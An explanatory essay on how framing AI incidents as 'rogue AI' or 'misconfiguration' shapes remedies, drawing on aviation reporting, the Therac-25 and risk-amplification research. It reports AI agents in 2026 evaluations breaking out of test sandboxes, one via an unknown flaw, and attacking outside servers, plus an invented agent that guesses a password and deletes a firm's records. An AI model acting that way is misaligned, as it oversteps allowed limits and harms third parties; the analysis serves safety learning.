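# How the public framing of AI incidents shapes the safety lessons drawn from them

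## Why one AI incident can teach different lessons

An AI incident is an event in which the use of an AI system led to harm, or nearly did. Developers, regulators and journalists write accounts of these incidents, and others use those accounts to decide what to change, such as how a company trains its models, how it isolates its test networks or what a law requires. Two accounts can contain the same facts and still lead readers to different fixes, because each presents a different fact as the cause. The problem became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and using software) attacked real outside systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each organisation had to explain why.

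### An invented case, told twice

A company wants to know how good its newest model is at finding security holes. An engineer builds a small network of dummy machines, hides a file on one of them and instructs an agent to fetch it. The engineer also tells the agent that it has no internet connection. But on Tuesday a contractor opened a connection to install an update and forgot to close it. A colleague noticed on Wednesday and sent a message, which nobody answered. On Thursday the agent fails to reach the dummy machine and tries other addresses. It gets a reply from the server of a small parcel firm and guesses the password. While searching for the file, it deletes a week of delivery records.

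In a rogue-AI account of the incident, the main cause is the model's own behaviour. A company's AI went outside its exercise, broke into an outside firm's server and destroyed the firm's records, though nobody had asked it to do anything to that firm. The remedies are to retrain the model to check whose machine it has reached, test for this behaviour before release, and withhold the model if the behaviour persists. Some readers will also conclude that the whole industry should slow down.

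The other way of describing the incident begins with the contractor. Engineers gave a program the job of breaking into computers, told it that it was offline, and left it connected to the internet. In this misconfiguration account, the main cause is a faulty set-up by people. The remedies don't require changing the model. They are to close the connection, block outgoing traffic by default, check the isolation before every run, watch the logs, and write instructions that name the permitted targets.

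Both accounts can be told using only true sentences. They differ in what communication researchers call the frame. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces Robert Entman's definition, in which to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." so as to promote a certain view of the problem, its cause, its moral weight or its treatment. In an account of an incident, the frame is the choice of what to present as the cause, who is responsible and what should be done. Both kinds of account appear in real coverage. The technology site TechSpot opened its story on Anthropic's incidents by saying that models "went rogue and hacked three organizations", and described the misunderstanding behind the open connection a few paragraphs later. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild*, a consumer explainer on the "rogue AI" headlines, attributed OpenAI's case to safety limits that were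 "either missing or incomplete" and to an agent that then took the shortest route.

### The parts of the case

Organisations differ on how much harm an event must do before it counts as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, also uses "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Counting near misses as incidents makes sense when the aim is to learn. If the parcel firm had chosen a better password, the agent would have behaved in the same way and the network would have been just as open.

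A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software, instructions and tools through which it works as an agent. Many researchers say "scaffolding" instead, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as additional software that helps AI models and systems perform certain tasks. In the invented case, the harness includes the untrue sentence about having no internet connection.

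The dummy network was supposed to be a sandbox, a computing environment that its builders intend to isolate from other systems. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that security engineers use the word for restrictions on what an untrusted program may reach, while AI researchers also use it for simulators and supervised trials, which have different kinds of boundaries. Their model of a sandbox has separate terms for the boundary, the monitors that record a run, the means of intervening in it, and the risk that remains despite all of these. Separating them is useful because the boundary can fail while the monitors still work, which gives someone a chance to stop the run.

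The forgotten connection was an infrastructure failure, meaning a fault in the isolation, access rights, network or monitoring around a model. Wednesday's unanswered message was an organisational failure, meaning a fault in how people decided, communicated or responded. A company that only closes the connection has done nothing to prevent another unanswered message.

The remaining factor is the agent's propensity, meaning how often, in a stated set-up, it takes a given kind of action when it can. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes propensity, what a model would do, from capability, what it can do. To isolate propensity, the test gives the agent the capability. Each task comes with two simulated tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful, and an explicit warning about the harmful one. The safe tool keeps returning errors while the researchers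 apply pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and record how often the agent turns to the harmful tool.

A model's measured propensity to misbehave can depend heavily on the test set-up. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced a harmful tool's alarming name with a bland one, leaving its function and the warnings unchanged, the propensity score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that adding scaffolding made some models more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user against the evidence) and others less. That study covered mild failings and not break-ins, but its results are a reason not to quote a propensity as a fixed property of the model.

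### A cause and "the" cause

The parcel firm would have kept its records if the connection had been closed, if the agent had stopped at the password prompt, or if anyone had answered Wednesday's message. The open connection, the agent's failure to stop and the unanswered message are therefore all causes in the sense that the philosopher David Lewis made standard in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his guiding idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference". Lawyers know the same idea as the necessary-condition test, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely used test of whether something contributed causally to a result.

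A long-standing objection to the test is that it counts too many things as causes. The firm would also have kept its records if it had picked a stronger password, if the company had never built the model, or if the firm had gone on using paper. John Stuart Mill concluded that it is arbitrary to call any one such condition the cause, a thesis that a book review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science calls Millean parity. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré rejected it. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they thought courts separate causes from mere conditions by distinctions people already use in everyday judgement. Their two main principles were abnormality and choice, meaning that people pick out departures from the normal run of things and deliberate actions. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers checked both principles against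 experimental psychology and found good support for them.

So the selection probably isn't arbitrary, but people can still disagree about which cause to select for an AI incident. What counts as abnormal depends on what one is used to. An engineer who runs sealed tests every day finds the open connection abnormal, but expects a program told to break into computers to do so. A newspaper reader has no expectations about network settings and finds it very odd that a machine broke into a parcel firm's computers. The principle of choice also leaves room for disagreement, since Hart and Honoré had human choices in mind and people disagree about whether an agent's action is similar enough to one. If it is, the agent resembles a burglar who walks through an unlocked door, and most people blame the burglar. Otherwise, the agent is more like water coming through a gap in a dyke, which most people blame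 on whoever left the gap.

Safety researchers mostly avoid singling out one cause of an incident as the real one. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Training and design choices make an agent prone to fail, conditions such as its tools and inputs trigger the failure, and errors in how the agent reads its situation or selects an action come last. When a factor fits more than one category, they advise putting it where it best helps to find a remedy. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent send someone's private data to a stranger, for example, the developer can both improve the filtering of the agent's inputs and block the page, without first deciding which fault was the real one.

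### Three chances multiplied

A little arithmetic makes the same point more exactly. For harm of this kind to occur, a path out has to be open, the agent has to take it, and nobody must stop the agent in time:

chance of harm = chance that a path is open × chance that the agent takes it if open × chance that nobody stops it

As an invented example, suppose people leave a path open in 2% of runs, the agent takes an open path 10% of the time, and monitoring misses half of those cases. Over 10,000 runs, on average, 200 would have an open path, the agent would take it in 20, and 10 would end in harm, or one run in a thousand.

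Halving any one of the factors cuts the number of runs that end in damage from ten to five. Engineers could leave 100 paths open instead of 200, retrain the model so that it takes an open path 5% of the time, or improve monitoring so that it misses a quarter of the cases instead of half. Bringing any one factor to zero prevents all ten, so by that measure each factor is responsible for 100% of the harm, and the three shares add up to 300%. The formula therefore can't show which factor was the "real" cause. Cost can still be a reason to choose one fix over another, since it may well be cheaper to halve a miss rate of one in two than an error rate of one in fifty, but that depends on budgets and engineering.

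The formula also covers tests in which the path is open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, so the first factor was 1. If the other two invented figures stay the same, the chance of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.05. There was also no forgotten connection that could be called a misconfiguration.

### Where the multiplication misleads

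The formula works as a guide to repairs only if someone can change one factor without changing the others, which isn't possible when a capable agent can open a path itself. Suppose the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox software and gets out in one of every hundred properly sealed runs. Of 10,000 runs, 200 still have a path that people left open, and the agent takes it in 20 of those. It also escapes in 98 of the 9,800 sealed runs. The monitoring misses half of these 118 escapes, so 59 runs end in damage. If the company makes sure nobody leaves a connection open again, the number falls to 50. Halving how often the agent takes either route would bring it to about 30. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) drew this distinction between Anthropic's models, which went through a path that was already open, and OpenAI's, which had exploited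 an unknown flaw to get out.

Such an agent also complicates the necessary-condition test. If it escaped through the forgotten connection but would otherwise have escaped through the flaw, the connection made no difference to the outcome, even though the agent used it. Philosophers illustrate this problem with two assassins. One shoots the dictator, but the other would have fired if she hadn't. The death doesn't depend on her shot, yet she plainly killed him. An investigator who asks only whether the outcome would have happened anyway can therefore dismiss a real fault.

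The factor that looks like the model's own may also depend on the engineers' mistakes. In the invented case, part of the 10% may come from the false statement that the agent was offline, since an agent told this has some reason to treat every machine it reaches as fake. If so, correcting that one sentence in the harness would lower the 10% without any retraining.

The second complication is that the repairs differ in how many environments they affect. Suppose the company runs the same model in fifty test environments, a thousand runs in each, all with the original odds. It should expect about 50 damaging runs. Permanently sealing the environment where the parcel firm's trouble began prevents one of them. Halving the propensity prevents 25, provided that the propensity carries over from one environment to the next. There is some evidence that propensities do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You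 Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) deliberately strengthened or weakened a trait in models from six families, estimated its strength on one benchmark, and could then predict behaviour on held-out tasks. But they studied harmless traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. A readiness to break into servers may not carry over in the same way, and the renamed tools in the test by Sehwag and colleagues are a reason for caution.

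The comparison does not always favour work on the model, however. A rule that blocks outgoing traffic by default in all fifty environments covers as many of them as retraining does, and it will still apply to next year's model, whose propensities nobody has measured yet.

The practical worry is that either account could lead people to fix too little. A company that accepts the misconfiguration account may close one connection but keep using a model that will do the same thing through the next one. If it accepts the rogue-AI account, it may retrain the model and put it back to work in an office where warnings still go unanswered. But framing may hardly matter if engineers fix whatever problems they find in the logs, regardless of the news coverage. Anthropic's July report called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well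 its conduct matches what its makers intend). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues.

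## How aviation, medicine and software engineering learned to report accidents, from the 1970s

Air accident investigators have had much longer than AI companies to learn that first explanations are often incomplete. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died.

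The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the crew's decision to a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly and to confusion over controllers' terminology, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same spot six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots reported it to their company, which warned its other pilots, but nobody had a way to tell TWA. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also heard about it but said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association.

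The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive some penalties for people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. William Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Reynard later directed for NASA, opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. Railways, hospitals, fire services and the builders of some AI incident databases have since copied the model.

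### What reporters get and what the reports can count

Anyone in aviation can send in a report, and most come from pilots. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and address. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter to clear up details. They then stamp the strip, return it as proof of filing and remove anything else that could identify the people or companies involved. They record what contributed to the event and what kept it from becoming an accident.

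People who file reports get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, which lawyers call use immunity. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it learns about in some other way, subject to conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years and must have sent the report within ten days. The FAA can still put the violation on record, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension. Reynard thought a reporting system needed use immunity but could manage without the waiver.

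By April 2026 people had filed over 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). These reports can't be used to measure how dangerous flying is, because NASA doesn't check whether they are true and nobody knows how many people saw something and didn't report it. NASA's analysts aren't allowed to contact a second witness. The FAA advises against using the data to identify trends.

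Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. This 39% drop came in a year when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. When the total rose back above 100,000 in 2023, NASA called the rise a sign of a "healthy safety culture", as AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported. That may well be right, but an increase in real danger would also raise the total. NASA tried to measure how often incidents actually occurred by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. The National Research Council later found the survey's design too flawed for this purpose, according to Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*.

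The reports are much better at revealing hazards, because a single accurate report is enough to reveal one. After a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles in 2023, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts about such hazards, though it can't order anyone to act on them.

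### Active errors and latent conditions

Shappell and Wiegmann's *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000) estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. The British psychologist James Reason argued that fixing the conditions behind such errors should take priority over improving pilots. He distinguished active errors, which people make at the controls or the bedside and which take effect almost at once, from latent conditions, which designers, managers and rule-makers create and which can exist in a system for years without causing harm. On Flight 514, the early descent was an active error and the poor chart was a latent condition. Because a latent condition exists before the accident, somebody can find it and fix it in advance, which is impossible with an active error.

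Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. In the 2000 article that brought this picture to doctors, he called blaming individuals emotionally satisfying but counterproductive, according to the summary in Psych Safety's *Human Error*. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, matter partly because a single one can open holes in several slices at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that three defences each fail on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail together on one day in a million. But if the company is so short of staff on one day in a thousand that none of the three works, the chance of a triple failure rises to about one in a thousand, even though each defence on its own looks almost as reliable as before.

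Shappell and Wiegmann turned Reason's idea into a checklist, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They had noticed that most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, which made it hard to work out remedies from the records. HFACS has four levels, and an investigator could record a finding about Flight 514 at each one.

| HFACS level | What belongs there | Flight 514 |
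|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the people at the controls | The crew descended to 1,800 feet too early, believing they had clearance |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of the crew, their communication and their surroundings | Crew and controller understood the clearance differently, the chart was poor and cloud hid the mountain |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, including failure to correct a known problem | The FAA had heard about the United near miss and had not acted on it |
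| Organisational influences | Resources, climate and procedures higher up | No procedure existed for passing one airline's warning to the others |

An investigator who fills in only the top row will recommend retraining crews and miss the case for a national reporting system, which comes from the bottom row. But the classification takes some judgement. The original scheme had no natural place for a bad chart, and later versions added a category for surroundings and equipment. The third row is more debatable because TWA's managers didn't know about the near miss. It has an entry only if the FAA counts as a supervisor, so someone who studied TWA alone could reasonably leave it blank.

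The NTSB's members had all read the same evidence but disagreed about the probable cause. The majority cited the crew's decision to descend, while the dissenters cited the controller's failure to give the crew an altitude restriction.

### Why investigators find the causes they find

Investigators judge people's decisions knowing an outcome that those people could not yet know. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes experiments that tested how much difference this knowledge makes. People read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had actually happened, with a different outcome given to each group.

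People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among people who didn't know the outcome and 38.4% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, and they still rated the reported outcome as more likely. This is worrying for accident investigators because it suggests that trying to ignore the outcome isn't enough to remove its influence.

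The original experiments were small, and attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. In one of the failures, from 2025, the researchers concluded that the original replicates poorly. Hindsight bias is still worth guarding against, but Fischhoff's percentages are not a reliable measure of how far a typical investigator goes wrong.

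The method of investigation can also affect what investigators find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals. All eight rest on the assumption that accidents come from chains of causes that combine, and all instruct investigators to look at people, technology, organisation and information. An investigator who follows such a manual will look for failed links in the chain, and will find it harder to recognise an accident in which every part worked as designed but the parts interacted badly. The comparison covered only the manuals' instructions, so it can't show how often investigators miss something in practice.

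For a follow-up study, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 Swedish investigators. Many investigations looked no deeper once they reached a cause with an available remedy, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, *What you find is not always what you fix*.

It is less clear how often official investigators simply blame the crew. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* cites a 2009 study by Richard Holden of the findings on 27 major aviation accidents. Investigators had named pilots or flight crew as main causes in 26 of them (96%). Holloway and Johnson, who disagree with the usual criticism of investigators, found that reports from major NTSB investigations of aviation, marine, rail, road and pipeline accidents cited organisational factors more often than simple human errors.

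Both findings could be true. If a report lists one crew error and four organisational failings, the accident may be the crew's fault in a count of accidents, but it adds four organisational factors and only one crew factor to a count of factors. That would mean the NTSB looks beyond the crew more than its critics say, and that people who read only its short statement of probable cause may not realise this.

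### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. The machine could aim a weak beam of electrons at the patient or fire a far stronger beam into a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but AECL relied much more on software in the Therac-25.

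Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, overdosed six people. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents, largely from public documents, because nobody had officially investigated them. The first patient was a woman in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could have caused her burn, and AECL said it could not.

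In July 1985 a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a patient a huge dose while its display showed that the patient had received none. When the machine stopped in the middle of the treatment, the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after such stops, and kept pressing it until the machine shut down altogether.

AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a brief failure in one of the small switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and they found that a single wrong signal could make the computer register the wrong position. They redesigned the switch arrangement and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted to regulators that they couldn't be sure of the exact cause.

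In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin. The hospital asked AECL about it, and AECL replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have been responsible. The staff were also told that there had been no similar incidents, although there had been two. In a letter that Leveson and Turner reprint, the staff later wrote that with a safety gain that large, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

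In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back and corrected it within seconds, but the machine was already setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and one part of the program did not register the change. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received far too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know that he had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get off the table. The second pulse hit him too, and he died five months later.

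AECL's engineers tested the machine, couldn't reproduce the fault and suggested that the hospital look for an electrical problem. An outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator saw the same message, "Malfunction 54", and another patient received a fatal overdose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the steps with her until they could produce the message at will. The fault appeared only when someone typed quickly, and AECL's engineers had been entering the data too slowly to see it.

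The last accident, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different error. The program added one to a counter on each pass through a routine and skipped a safety check whenever the counter read zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place.

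Four of the six overdoses therefore came after the switch repair, and in the three whose mechanism is known, the fault was in the software. The claimed 100,000-fold gain could apply only to accidents that began with a switch. If switches had accounted for one overdose in ten, a perfect repair would have prevented 10% of them. *The Therac-25 Incidents* makes the related criticism that such calculations typically treat failures as independent and leave out what is hard to quantify, in this case the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had also left out software errors.

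The switch theory resembles the misconfiguration account of an AI incident. It was a plausible explanation involving an ordinary fault that an engineer could fix within weeks. But AECL treated a suspicion as a finding, then dismissed the next patient's injury partly because it was confident in the repair.

Finding the typing fault in the Therac-25's software wasn't enough, because the same program contained another fault. Leveson and Turner describe the repairs that AECL announced in February 1987, which included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the cause. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups of this kind, they often control them with software.

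### Blameless reporting and just culture

The operator in Tyler helped to find the fault because she could say exactly what she had typed, including her mistake. People who expect to be fired for a mistake have good reason to leave it out. Blameless reporting is meant to remove that reason by promising that an honest account of an error won't lead to punishment. Dekker (2017) explains the idea behind it by contrasting an old view of human error, in which the error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a new view, in which investigators start from the error and ask how people's tools, tasks and workplace led to it.

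Software engineers took up the practice in the 2010s under the name "blameless postmortem", which John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy popularised in 2012. A well-known example comes from GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. In January 2017 one of its engineers, trying to repair a copy of a database, deleted files from the live one instead, and users lost about six hours of data. GitLab published a long account that left out the engineer's name and explained why the company couldn't simply restore the data. Its regular backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and a mail server had been rejecting the emails that should have warned the staff, problems that dismissing the engineer would not have fixed.

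Critics object that blamelessness can let organisations avoid responsibility. If every error is a symptom of the system, then so is a manager's decision to cut the maintenance budget, perhaps under pressure from shareholders, and the search for causes moves upwards without reaching anyone who is held accountable. Organisations may find this convenient, because issuing a public statement about "systemic factors" is easier than admitting that a particular director ignored a warning.

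Supporters of "just culture", an approach that Reason helped to develop, accept part of this. They would protect people who make honest mistakes and punish those who are reckless or cause harm deliberately. One of Reason's tests is whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the person achieves little. A 2026 article on health software, *Why digital health fails silently*, likewise argues that professionals remain responsible even when the system is held to account.

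The FAA's conditions put that line into practice. The original 1976 waiver was broader, and the FAA narrowed it in 1979 despite protests from pilots' groups that people would stop reporting. People kept reporting, and the number of reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 8,800 a month in 2023. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have provoked a backlash and ended the whole programme.

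The line is still hard to draw fairly, because whoever decides whether an act was reckless usually knows what it led to. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that knowing about a bad outcome makes it look more foreseeable than it was. Qualifying for the FAA's waiver also depends partly on luck, because the rules exclude accidents. A crew that descends too early can qualify if it misses the mountain, but not if it hits the mountain and survives.

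Just culture also deals more with employees than with their employers. Many airlines now run their own schemes, in which pilots report to the company under limited protection. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses it or helps a competitor, and that other companies can't learn from what it withholds. United's warning in 1974 reached only its own pilots and the FAA. Most airline schemes now support sharing their data with NASA.

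## How public concern about a risk grows or fades: research since 1988

The lessons people draw from an accident depend partly on how many of them hear about it and how worried they become. United's 1974 warning hardly spread, but the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania changed the entire nuclear industry, even though it released so little radioactivity that it probably killed nobody. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to explain why public worry so often has little to do with the number of people hurt.

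Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By that measure, a hazard that kills ten people every year is equal to one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000. Most people don't see the two as equal. They also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and whether it could turn into a catastrophe. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to connect the engineers' measure with these reactions by proposing a framework for how concern grows (amplification) or fades (attenuation) as news of a risk passes through people and institutions.

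### From an event to its ripple effects

The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. Hardly anyone experiences it directly. Most people receive signals (pieces of information) about it through people and organisations known in the framework as amplification stations. These include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the reporters and campaigners who publicise it, and the friend who mentions it at work. Each station ignores some signals, strengthens or weakens others, and passes on a new message.

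A message can contain a fact, a conclusion drawn from it, a value judgement and a symbol. In the invented parcel-firm case, the fact is that an agent logged in to a stranger's server. A reporter might conclude that such agents are hard to contain, add that the company should never have run the test, and illustrate the story with a robot from a film. Kasperson and colleagues thought adding or removing symbols may be the single most powerful way to change how a message affects people.

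The selection of which facts reach the public can begin before any reporter is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was very worried about them, although it knew that people were also exposed to significant amounts through emissions from leaded petrol. Politicians and reporters therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but nothing about the air. This matters for AI incidents because reporters can't easily identify a cause that the developer's own investigation left out.

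People then decide what the message means and whether to act on it. Kasperson and colleagues expected concern to rise with the amount of coverage, even when it is accurate and balanced, because repetition keeps people's attention on one danger and away from others. They also expected concern to rise when experts disagree in public, since people may conclude that nobody understands the hazard. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

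People can amplify a risk without any news coverage, and they also judge the coverage they see. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment in which Moussaid and colleagues sent a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people, who amplified the risk as they passed the message on. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, examined newspaper and television coverage from the first half of 1999. It found that members of the public weighed news reports against their own experience and what they already knew.

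In the last step, people's responses cause secondary effects. People may stop buying a product, sue, protest, lose trust in an agency or press for a new law, and these effects can spread to people who had nothing to do with the original event. In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were delighted at first, but then worldwide sales fell by more than 25%, including theirs. Other people then react to the secondary effects, which is why Kasperson and colleagues compared the process to ripples on a pond.

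Responses can also change the physical danger, sometimes for the worse. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

### Signal value

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped develop the framework, gave its best-known explanation for large reactions to small accidents, which is that some events have high signal value, meaning they suggest that a new risk has appeared or that a known risk is more serious than people thought. A train crash can kill many people without causing much concern beyond their families and friends, because people believe they understand railways. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause far more concern, because it suggests that those in charge don't understand or control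 the technology and that worse accidents may follow.

Three Mile Island fits this description. During the accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people near the plant and far beyond it. The accident ruined the plant's owner financially, led to stricter regulation, increased opposition to nuclear power and reduced reactor operation worldwide. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that it may even have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

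Such a reaction can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people are 90% sure that a new kind of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, and think there is a 10% chance that the true rate is once in 100 years. On average, they expect about 0.0011 accidents a year. If the first plant has an accident in its first year, they should become about 92% sure that the higher rate is the true one, and their expected rate should rise about eightfold, even if nobody was hurt. One more railway crash should hardly change anyone's estimate, because the rate for railways is fairly well known from decades of records.

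Public statements also have signal value. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that if officials resign on grounds of conscience, others may infer that managers are hiding something. In another of their examples, a regulator announces that the contamination in a town's water is a very low risk compared with other risks, and residents may infer that the regulator doesn't care about them.

Signal value also helps to explain why the choice between a rogue-AI account and a misconfiguration account affects more than the choice of repairs. The rogue-AI account presents the parcel firm's loss as evidence of a new danger, so readers have reason to expect more and worse, while the misconfiguration account makes it look like an ordinary, familiar computing mistake. The misconfiguration account can also cause concern, because a forgotten connection and an unanswered warning may convince readers that the company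 isn't in control of what it is testing, which is another high-signal message on Kasperson and colleagues' list.

### Risks that fade

Kasperson and colleagues wrote less about attenuation than about amplification, but their examples of attenuation probably involve far more deaths. They listed smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon (a radioactive gas that collects in houses) and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens found in peanut butter). All of these risks were well documented in 1988, but the public showed relatively little interest in them.

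Familiarity is part of the reason road deaths cause little lasting public concern. Someone who has driven to work a thousand times without a crash has been reassured each time, without learning how driving compares with other risks. The harm also tends to come one victim at a time, while newspapers and broadcasters favour rare and dramatic events. Road traffic kills about 1.19 million people a year, according to *Language Matters*, by von Schneidemesser and Caviola, which describes public outcry about it as sporadic and short-lived. In Germany alone, 2,839 people died on the roads in 2023, or nearly eight a day.

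One more death on the road has little signal value because it tells people almost nothing new about how dangerous roads are, but it is no less serious for the person who dies. If the public reacted only to informative events, it would put very little effort into dealing with hazards that kill at a steady rate.

Some attenuation is unavoidable because people meet too many risks in a day to think about them all. Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation indispensable for coping with these risks. It becomes harmful when it holds back worthwhile protective measures. Institutions can also attenuate a risk, by filing a report where nobody will read it or by treating the risk as another department's responsibility.

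Near misses seem especially likely to fade from public attention because they leave no victims to write about. Repetition could also make AI incidents fade. The first agent to escape its sandbox is news, but if escapes happened every month, reporters might reasonably stop covering them, even though each one might involve a more capable model and a better-connected network. The public would then be paying less attention while the danger was growing.

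Attenuation is also harder to study than amplification. Accidents that caused an uproar are easy to list, but a researcher looking for serious hazards that went unnoticed needs evidence other than records of public concern.

### What the evidence shows about coverage

*Social amplification of risk*, an early test of the framework, used a database of 128 hazard events, mostly from the preceding ten years. Renn and others also used this database in 1992. The researchers compared how physical consequences, press coverage and public perceptions contributed to social and economic effects. They concluded that amplification substantially shaped the nature and size of those effects, so physical harm alone didn't account for them. They also found that amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the risks and events.

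The second result is evidence against the view that public alarm is arbitrary, or that newspapers can inflate any risk they like. But the two results don't show what causes what. Heavy coverage may worry people, worried people may attract heavy coverage, and a frightening event may cause both. The database also had to leave out any hazard that nobody had noticed.

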